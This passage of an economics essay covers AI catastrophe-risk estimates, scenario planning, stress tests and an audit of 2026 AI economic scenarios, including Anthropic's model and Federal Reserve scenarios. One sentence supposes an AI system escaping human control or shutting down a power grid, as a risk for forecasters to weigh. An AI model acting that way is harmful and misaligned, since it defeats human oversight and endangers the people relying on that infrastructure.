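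Forecasters could easily add an attack to their scenarios. One that halved output for a month by disabling payments or electricity would reduce that year's GDP by about 4 percent, before counting bankruptcies or damaged equipment. That is more than twice a normal year's growth. Most of the output would return once the systems were working again, so it would be useful to estimate how long repairs would take and who could keep operating in the meantime.

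### What experts think the chances are

Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe vary widely. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to Moneywise, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

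Individuals differ even more. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the odds that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years when he spoke to the BBC in December 2024. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction.

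| Who | What | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or something similarly bad | No date | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton (2024) | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years | 10–20% |

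These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster caused by AI, but 10 percent for the same disaster caused by people losing control of AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent chance of a disaster by doubling the 10 percent figure to allow for harms short of extinction.

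A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either, because short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk. The superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk, had also underestimated AI's progress. The people who gave high estimates often work in AI. They may understand it better, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought it was very important.

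With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, Jones calculates that the highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent, above the superforecasters' estimate and below Hubinger's. Because expert estimates fall on both sides of that limit, they can't settle whether such growth would be worth the danger.

### "These numbers are invented"

Many of these probabilities are guesses, and some economists who use them admit it. Jones called his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". Weitzman described his own probabilities of extreme warming as "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

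Leaving a catastrophe out of a forecast gives it a probability of zero, which is also an invented number and is harder to defend than 1 percent. Whether published scenarios should include probabilities is a separate question, since a planner can consider a loss without knowing exactly how likely it is.

The way round the difficulty is to work backwards. Instead of asking how likely the loss is, ask how likely it would have to be to change the decision. In the worked example with the 60 percent loss, the gamble stops being worth taking when the probability of the loss reaches:

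- 11 percent at a coefficient of 0
- 7 percent at 1
- 4 percent at 2
- 2 percent at 3

A finance ministry that is confident the true figure is below 1 percent can stop its analysis there. One that can't rule out 5 percent should look for cheap ways to reduce the danger and avoid commitments it can't reverse. Neither needs to know the exact probability. Jones's second model works the same way. It calculates the highest acceptable risk, and readers judge whether the real risk is higher.

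The objection is valid against false precision, and against multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss and concluding that the result outweighs everything else, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. A severe scenario should be included if its proponents can explain how it would happen and name something that would make it less likely or less harmful.

### "Economists should leave this to others"

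Economists have no special insight into how likely an AI system is to escape human control or shut down a power grid. They should use estimates from computer scientists and security specialists, including estimates that disagree with each other.

Forecasters can't leave AI's dangers entirely to other professions, though, because the gains and the dangers may both depend on AI being very capable. As Jones points out, AI capable enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity. A forecaster who includes a 32 percent gain has already assumed very capable AI, so the forecast is one-sided if it counts what that AI would produce but leaves out its dangers.

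Some of the questions are also economic, such as how much a country should spend to reduce a small risk and whether companies have enough reason to be careful. Engineers can't answer these just by knowing how a system might fail. By Jones's figures, a typical 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million, so removing a 0.1 percent chance of death is worth about $10,000 to that person, or a quarter of a year's consumption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies don't have enough reason to be careful, because others bear much of the damage.

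Economists have started on this work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the established topics in the economics of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists Jones as one of three leaders of the Fed's task force on technology and jobs, and in July it listed him as on leave at Anthropic. The other two are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. All three have ties to companies that profit from AI, so outside economists have good reason to check how the task force treats the worst cases.

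## Use what scenario planning has learned

Governments and companies often have to prepare for events whose probability nobody knows. Scenario planners do this by writing several contrasting accounts of the future and checking how a decision would turn out in each. A finance ministry can use this method to find which of its plans would fail if the headline forecast of AI's effect on growth were wrong, but not to estimate how much growth AI will add.

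### The procedure

Herman Kahn developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, where he worked through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Pierre Wack and his colleagues adapted it for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell around 1970, as Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recounts. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, later set out ten steps in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* (1995). These are the main ones, for a ministry deciding how much of an expected AI gain to spend:

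1. **Fix the decision.** The ministry states what it might commit to and for how long, such as permanent spending in a budget for 2028 to 2032.
2. **Separate what is settled from what is uncertain.** Wack's example of something settled is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later, and nobody needs a crystal ball to know it. For the ministry, the number of people reaching pension age by 2032 is nearly settled, but the labour share isn't.
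3. **Choose the uncertainties that matter most.** The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, ranks driving forces by importance and by uncertainty. Many planners take the top two and combine their extremes, which gives four scenarios.
4. **Build coherent stories.** Schoemaker's checks include whether the outcomes can occur together, and whether a story leaves a powerful group in a position that it dislikes and could change. Citrini's crisis does badly on the second check, because Congress and the Federal Reserve hardly respond.
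5. **Test the plans.** The ministry works out how each plan would do in every scenario.
6. **Name warning signs.** It picks figures that would diverge early, such as payroll tax receipts falling while GDP grows, and decides in advance what it would do.

The fifth step doesn't require probabilities. In this invented example, the first three columns of figures give each plan's net benefit in billions of dollars. "Regret" is how much worse a plan does than the best plan in the same scenario.

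| Plan | Boom | Modest gain | Bust | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the whole expected gain now | 30 | 5 | −40 | 40 |
| Spend half | 20 | 8 | −15 | 15 |
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

A ministry that wants to minimize its largest regret would spend half. Without the bust column, the largest regrets become 3, 10 and 20, and the ministry would spend everything. Leaving out one bad scenario changes the decision, even though every remaining number is correct. But one absurdly bad scenario can also determine the choice under this rule, so someone has to justify including each scenario.

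### Why Shell's first scenarios changed nothing

In 1971 Shell's planners wrote four scenarios. One extended the existing plan, one tripled the taxes that oil-producing governments collected, one had slow economic growth, and one had more coal and nuclear power. They seemed to cover a wide range, but Shell's top managers couldn't find a use for them.

The range wasn't wide enough either. In all four scenarios, producing governments took less than $5 a barrel, in 1970 prices, through 1985. In January 1974 they set their take at $7, which was nearly $6 in 1970 prices.

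Wack complained that most scenarios "merely quantify alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", such as oil at $20 or $40. Managers already know that prices go up and down, so these scenarios don't change how they understand the market. Two AI scenarios have the same flaw if productivity growth rises by half a point in one and a point and a half in the other, but both assume that displaced workers quickly find new jobs.

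For the next set of scenarios, the planners looked at what each oil producer wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so Iran would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump more. No country had both huge reserves and a pressing need for the money. The planners concluded that a disruption was almost certain, but they didn't know when it would come or how large it would be.

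Many managers still expected business as usual, so the planners wrote down what that would require. They called the result the "three miracles" scenario:

- Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once. Shell's own staff gave each region a 30 percent chance, so for just three independent regions the chance would be under 3 percent.
- Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers.
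- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity.

Anyone can do this with an optimistic AI projection: list everything that has to go right, then ask how likely it all is together.

Even this set led no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres to act. In 1973 the planners added "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years later, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They also simulated an oil shock before, during and after a recession. The Arab oil embargo began that October, and the price of oil had roughly quadrupled by January.

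Wack credits the scenarios with helping Shell adapt. But he ran the exercise, his account covers only one company, and he admits that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts.

Other organisations have ignored scenarios that turned out to be useful. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 the center's leaders rejected scenarios that gave private companies a large role, because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They wrote their own, more familiar scenarios instead. SpaceX, a private company, has flown NASA's astronauts since 2020. The rejected scenarios did have some influence later, as the center began to form partnerships with industry.

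### Low, middle and high

Wack's second 1985 article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, warns against presenting three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because managers will treat the middle one as the forecast. He preferred one scenario close to what managers already expected, with its weak points spelled out, and two others that were qualitatively different.

The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, had the same worry when it designed its greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. According to its *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines*, the writing team chose four storylines partly because an even number makes it harder to pick out a "central" case.

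The bigger problem with using low, middle and high scenarios for AI is that all the outcomes tend to move together. If the "high" case has the most output, wages and tax revenue, no case shows output rising while wages fall. A finance ministry would learn more from two scenarios with the same GDP but different labour shares than from three different values of GDP.

### Does it improve decisions?

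Scenario planning is an old method, but very few experiments have tested it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all with students, and two of them had conflicting results.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students estimate ranges for figures such as profit margins. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they became less overconfident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked psychology students to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate decades ahead. Those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, but his students knew more about their subject than Kuhn and Sniezek's did.

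Schoemaker also found that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges, because they didn't believe their own reasons. A set of AI scenarios with an unconvincing catastrophe could therefore leave readers less worried than a set without one.

The third experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), is more favourable to scenario planning. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

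At three US transport agencies, Phadnis and colleagues asked company owners, shipping executives, government planners and other experts to judge proposed investments, such as roads and ports, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire at the start, again after spending the morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing about the other scenarios in the afternoon.

At the second agency, the scenarios changed 70 percent of the judgements, but average confidence was 81 percent both before and after.

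The morning results are the most relevant to one-sided sets of scenarios. Experts who changed their minds after seeing a single scenario usually moved in the direction it favoured. When an investment was useful in that scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 percent across all investments. When it was wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were against it, compared with 53 percent across all investments. People who read only boom scenarios will probably become more favourable towards plans that depend on a boom.

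After seeing several scenarios, the experts at the third agency were more likely to prefer flexibility. The share of answers that recommended committing to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have produced some of the same change. The statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, though they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks.

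In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) found further support for this by comparing scenarios with forecasts directly. They asked people to use one or the other to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who used scenarios more often chose strategies that did reasonably well across the whole range of conditions.

There is decent evidence that using several scenarios leads people to choose plans that could work in more than one future. There is much less evidence that it corrects overconfidence, and no reliable evidence that it makes organisations more successful. One study linked scenario planning to higher profits, but profitable firms may just have more money to spend on planning.

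### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can make forecasts worse. He had experts on politics and economics think through different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including several ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent. *Mind Wide Open* reports that afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened.

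Specialists who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", were affected most, although they are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, dismissed the strange possibilities and did better this time.

Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100, turning a 40 percent chance into 25 percent. The estimates would then be consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

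This is consistent with the transport experiments, because Tetlock measured how well people estimated probabilities and Phadnis and colleagues measured which plans people preferred. Someone who overestimates the chance of a bust can still be right to want a budget that would still work in one.

Some specialists in energy forecasting go further and argue that detailed storylines generally make people overconfident. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed this with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although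 an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

Citrini's story has five links. If each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be 33 percent. A story about an AI boom has as many links, so readers should discount it in the same way.

Vivid stories also lead readers to underestimate whatever a set of scenarios omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full list attributed about 8 percent of failures to that last entry. Another group saw the list without several of the major causes, which should have raised the figure to about 47 percent, but it rose to only 14. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Readers of a scenario set with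 no recession in it are likely to underestimate the chance of one in the same way.

A planner can reduce both errors by starting with an outcome and then listing several ways it could happen. For example, tax revenue could end up 10 percent lower because of a slump, a fall in the labour share or a share-price crash. The outcome is more likely than any one of those stories, and listing several stops readers from focusing on just one.

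### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The 40 emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 caused the best-known argument about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* gives no probability for any of them and says that none is a best guess.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers needed to know which outcomes were likely, and that without guidance they would guess the odds themselves. He was proved right that same year, when Wigley and Raper published a probability range for global warming in which they treated all the scenarios as equally likely.

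Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which, unlike repeated measurements, don't follow a known distribution. People may also act on the projections and so change the result. Both points apply to AI, since a forecast of mass layoffs could lead a government to prevent them.

Refusing to assign probabilities makes sense for detailed scenarios. Each has almost no chance of coming true exactly, and three or four of them never cover every possibility, so probabilities that add up to 100 percent would be misleading. Refusing makes less sense for ranges, because forecasters can put odds on a statement like "The labour share will be below 55 percent in 2030" and score it later.

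In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners write the scenarios, then forecasters estimate the chances of nearer events that would show which scenario is coming about. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) argue for combining the two methods because each has its own strengths. The combination suits AI well, because forecasters are more accurate over short periods and a ministry can revise its plans as it learns which of these events have happened.

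How much the odds matter depends on the decision. A hospital can check whether its generators would last through a three-day power cut without knowing how likely one is, but a government choosing between a reserve of 2 percent of GDP and one of 10 percent needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

### Two climate precedents for one-sided sets

Climate researchers have published influential scenarios that left out bad economic outcomes. The IPCC deliberately excluded catastrophic futures from its 2000 set, and GDP growth ranges from "medium" to "very high" across all the scenario groups. It reasoned that if economies collapsed, emissions would probably be low and governments would have more urgent problems than the climate. Excluding these futures is sensible in a study of emissions, but it makes the set a poor guide to how economies might fare.

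Their successors, the shared socioeconomic pathways, describe five ways society might develop by 2100, and researchers use them to study both emissions and the damage from climate change. The economy grows in all five. World income per person grows about 0.8 percent a year in the poorest pathway, roughly doubling by the end of the century, and 3 percent a year in the richest, rising about fourteenfold.

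*On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Buhaug and Vestby, 2019) argued that the projections were too optimistic for poor and unstable countries, where war and political crises often interrupt growth. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess and colleagues, 2021) compared projections for 2005 to 2017 with what happened. Emissions grew more slowly than projected, largely because income per person did too.

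Assuming economic growth can bias climate scenarios in both directions. It raises projected emissions, and so warming, but it also makes the harm from warming look milder, since richer countries can afford sea walls and air conditioning. An AI scenario with strong growth likewise makes the harm from job losses look milder when it assumes that governments will have plenty of money to help people who lose their jobs.

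The second precedent is the climate scenarios that the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has published since 2020. Banks and insurers use them to estimate losses. Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) objected in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* that models of this kind largely left out tipping points, the thresholds beyond which changes such as melting ice sheets become hard to stop. The models also left out knock-on effects such as mass migration. As a result, some firms reported that severe warming would hardly hurt them.

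In 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage estimate, which raised the projected loss under current policies to about 15 percent of world GDP by 2050, well above its earlier projections. The new estimate still left out tipping points. In 2025 the NGFS added short-term scenarios in which the effects of disasters spread through supply chains and the financial system.

The new estimate came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, strongly influenced it. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025. The critics were still right that the older scenarios left out important harms, but pessimistic estimates need as much checking as optimistic ones.

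Companies can also misuse a balanced set of scenarios by picking only the favourable ones. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios had affected their plans. The companies used such different temperatures and data that investors could hardly compare the reports, which left companies room to pick favourable scenarios.

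### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test calculates how an institution would fare under a specified severe shock. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion in loans and $100 billion in capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and must keep at least $45 billion of that capital. If a recession costs it 4 percent of its loans, or $40 billion, it has $60 billion of capital left and passes.

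In early 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest American banks against a "more adverse" scenario, a recession in which unemployment averaged 8.9 percent that year and 10.3 percent the next. They estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion in that scenario, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, above the scenario's figure, and 9.6 percent in 2010, below it.

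The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test assumed that unemployment would rise to 10 percent, almost the rate in Citrini's crisis scenario, and that house prices would fall by a third. All 22 banks stayed above the minimum capital requirement. This is some reassurance about the banks, but not about unemployed people.

A stress test is reliable only if its scenario is severe enough and its model is sound. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the large US mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. Both had been passing their regulator's stress test, but the regulator had never updated the model's main estimates, and its scenario for house prices was too mild.

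A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. The bank in the example fails once it loses 5.5 percent of its loans, because that uses up the $55 billion it can spare. Its managers then look for events that could cause losses that large, including combinations that no standard scenario contains.

The method can also reveal dangers other than loan losses. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock got into trouble in 2007 because investors stopped lending to it, even though most of its borrowers were still paying. Managers who had started from "we can't pay our depositors" would soon have had to ask where the bank's money came from. Britain's financial regulator began requiring reverse stress tests in December 2010.

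A finance ministry can test its AI assumptions in the same way. Suppose it collects 24 percent of GDP in revenue and could borrow another 3 percent before lenders demanded much higher interest. Its budget fails if revenue falls by 12.5 percent. In the earlier tax examples, a lower labour share with a small gain in GDP cut revenue by 7 percent, and a slump that the central bank failed to prevent cut it by 9 percent. Neither would break the budget alone, so the ministry would look for something that could cut revenue further in the same year, such as a crash in AI shares that wiped out capital gains tax.

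## Audit the scenario sets published in 2026

A finance ministry testing its budget will probably use someone else's scenarios. Anthropic, two Federal Reserve officials, the forecasting company Oxford Economics and the Forecasting Research Institute all offer material it could use. Each would help with some of the earlier checks but not others.

### How Anthropic's model works

Korinek and colleagues start from the same task-based formula as Acemoglu, then add investment, unemployment and research. They divide US workers into two groups. In their scenarios, which end in 2030, AI can directly affect only the tasks of cognitive workers, the group of about 62 percent who have management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group includes everyone else, such as electricians and home care workers.

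For the middle scenario, which they call "substantial", the calculation runs like this:

1. **Work done with AI.** AI can help with or take over 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of that work. AI therefore plays a part in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all work.
2. **The saving.** On that work, productivity rises by 57 percent, or 0.45 in the logarithms the model uses. Labour makes up 60 percent of costs, so TFP rises by about 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent.
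3. **Who gets the income.** Software does three quarters of the AI work without a person, and the pay for that work goes to owners of capital. For every four tasks that software takes over, people get one new task.
4. **More capital.** Software needs computers to run on. As demand for them grows, their owners can charge more, and each 1 percent rise in what capital earns brings in 3 percent more of it.
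5. **The search for work.** Employers want fewer cognitive workers, and pay falls too slowly to keep them all in their jobs. Those who lose them look for work in the other group. A software engineer can't become an electrician overnight, so unemployment rises in the meantime.

The scenarios differ in what they assume for 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
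| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 10 percent of the work in 14 percent of tasks, or 1.4 percent overall. They took the 14 percent from data on how people use Claude. The 10 percent is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI, mostly for a few tasks each. To reach the 2030 values, the 1.4 percent must grow about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one.

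The set's best feature is that anyone can measure these inputs again in a year and see which scenario the economy is closest to. But Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the divergence to come after 2027, so early measurements may do little to distinguish the scenarios.

### Output rises in every scenario, and some workers lose in every scenario

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
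|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against the no-AI baseline | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, against baseline | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage, against baseline | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, against baseline | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive workers' total pay, against baseline | 0 | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
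| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

By the test in the opening section, the set is uniformly optimistic about output and the average wage. It is uniformly pessimistic about the labour share and cognitive workers' total pay, which fall below the baseline in every scenario. Even in the modest scenario, cognitive workers as a group earn less because there are fewer of them, although those who keep their jobs earn slightly more.

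Unemployment is the main drag on output in the model, but a weak one. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues' usual assumption about cognitive wages produces 11.9 percent unemployment and a 32.4 percent GDP gain. When they let those wages adjust instantly, unemployment is only 3.1 percent and the gain is 36.6 percent. Putting another 9 percent of the workforce out of a job therefore reduces the GDP gain by only about 4 percentage points.

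Cognitive workers lose out no matter how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjust instantly, nearly all of them have work, but their wage is 42 percent below the baseline. If wages adjust very slowly, their wage ends up 2.8 percent above the baseline, but 24 percent of them are unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. They add that compensation mostly didn't happen by itself after past upheavals, such as the surge of imports from China.

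### The average wage depends on a flood of investment

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent but TFP by only 3.1 percent, and extra capital accounts for the rest. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 56.3 percent larger.

Those percentages imply a large increase in investment. The model's economy starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the substantial scenario adds capital worth about half a year of GDP, and the extreme scenario adds about two years' worth. By a rough calculation, building this capital between mid-2026 and 2030 would take extra investment averaging 14 percent of GDP a year in the substantial scenario and 56 percent in the extreme one. For comparison, Furman estimates that all current US spending on data centres is 2.5 percent of GDP.

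The model doesn't include household saving, so it doesn't show where this money comes from. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build within a year or two and finance from all over the world. That argument is fair for chips, but less so for power stations and grid connections.

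They also reran the scenarios with other assumptions. The middle row below is the one they used for their main results.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in what it earns | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

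When capital is scarce, the average wage falls below the baseline in both scenarios, even though GDP rises. Firms that automate a task still need machines to do it, and if machines are hard to get, their owners can charge enough to take more than the full saving from automation.

Workers as a group can lose a great deal of income when capital is scarce. In the extreme scenario with scarce capital, GDP is 21.3 percent above the baseline, but the labour share falls to 41.2 percent. Total labour income is therefore about 17 percent lower than without AI (1.213 × 41.2 = 50, compared with 60).

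A footnote describes a smaller loss that would occur with less capable AI. It combines the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital, more automation, no new tasks and slower job searches. GDP is 7.2 percent above the baseline, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would have earned. Holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would use up 84 percent of the gain in GDP. Every input is within the ranges that Korinek and colleagues consider, so this could have been a fourth scenario, and a finance ministry would learn more from it than from the modest scenario.

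### What the set omits, and how its authors defend it

Korinek and colleagues name these omissions themselves:

- **Demand.** People who lose their jobs don't cut their spending in a way that costs others theirs.
- **Financial disruption.** There are no crashes, credit crunches or ordinary recessions.
- **Politics.** Governments don't respond, and nobody fights over the gains.
- **Catastrophe.** AI causes no disasters.
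- **Robots.** Machines make no rapid progress at physical work, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.
- **Lasting losses for individuals.** A displaced office worker who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once.

They write that the first of the big omissions, from catastrophe to market disruption, "could be important in any of our scenarios".

 

Fortune's complaint that the model has no demand side repeats a limitation the paper had already conceded. The paper's defence is that its scenarios show what different assumptions about AI would imply; they aren't predictions and carry no probabilities. This holds up as a defence of the paper, because two people who disagree about AI can each enter their own numbers and find out which one they disagree about.

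Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is the version of the scenarios most people will see. Visitors to this interactive page enter their own expectations and see the economy the model projects from them. The page's first finding is that AI grows the economy in every scenario, which follows almost directly from how the model works. It turns this into a prediction by stating that "The country's GDP will grow". The page lists its omissions in a disclaimer at the bottom. Visitors who expect a depression by 2030 cannot enter that expectation.

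The same problem affects Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults. Respondents predicted what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through the model and got a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Nobody asked the respondents about GDP, so this result isn't evidence that the public expects a boom. About 30 percent of them expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

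Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, commented on a draft. Several pointed out that owners of capital might receive more of the gains, and several said that wages in exposed jobs might fall behind wages in other jobs. Anthropic says it included both effects because of these comments, so outside review made the set less one-sided. Other objections remain open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

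Anthropic sells AI, and large projected gains make its product look valuable. It also published a scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That scenario is unlikely to appeal to those workers, though a warning of upheaval can also make a product look powerful. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check the paper's inputs, and the paper makes that easy.

### Two sets from the Federal Reserve

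Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, gave three scenarios in a February speech and stressed that the views were his own. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, describes them in words, with no figures for output or unemployment:

- **Gradual adoption.** Productivity grows as fast as in the late 1990s or faster. Some occupations disappear, but slowly enough for most people to retrain or find other work, and real wages rise.
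- **A "jobless boom".** AI agents replace many professionals, while robots and driverless vehicles take over factory and transport work. Layoffs soar, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable.
- **A stall.** AI stops improving for lack of data, electricity or money, or an investment bust cuts off the funding. The boost to productivity is small and fades.

Barr is unusually direct about the jobless boom. He says society would have to rethink its safety net, and that the record of helping workers through such changes is not encouraging. But he doesn't ask who would buy the economy's output with so few people in work, so his scenario also omits the fall in spending.

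In the stall, he expects the danger to move from workers to lenders. His precedents are the American railway bankruptcies of the early 1890s, which weakened banks before the Panic of 1893, and the telecoms bust, which led to the largest wave of bond defaults since the 1930s. He also sees a warning sign in company accounts, where some firms now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more, up from the three years firms used to allow for computer chips. Over five years, a $90 chip costs $18 a year on paper instead of $30, so profits look higher until the chip wears out.

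In February, Barr cited an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. Companies issued more than two thirds of that in the first ten months of 2026, so the stall would now do more financial damage than he had reason to expect.

Barr gives no probabilities, but he says that the evidence so far best fits gradual adoption and that he expects disruption to be painful but fairly short. These judgments are of some use to a planner, though he made them before much of the year's progress in AI agents.

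In November, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh presented three scenarios from the Board's staff. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes them at length. In the best scenario, workers and owners share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is also above its long-run average, but automation pushes unemployment above its normal level. In the worst, AI falls short of investors' expectations, share prices fall and the economy slows. Warsh said that "in time, the economy would recover, but without the productivity gains."

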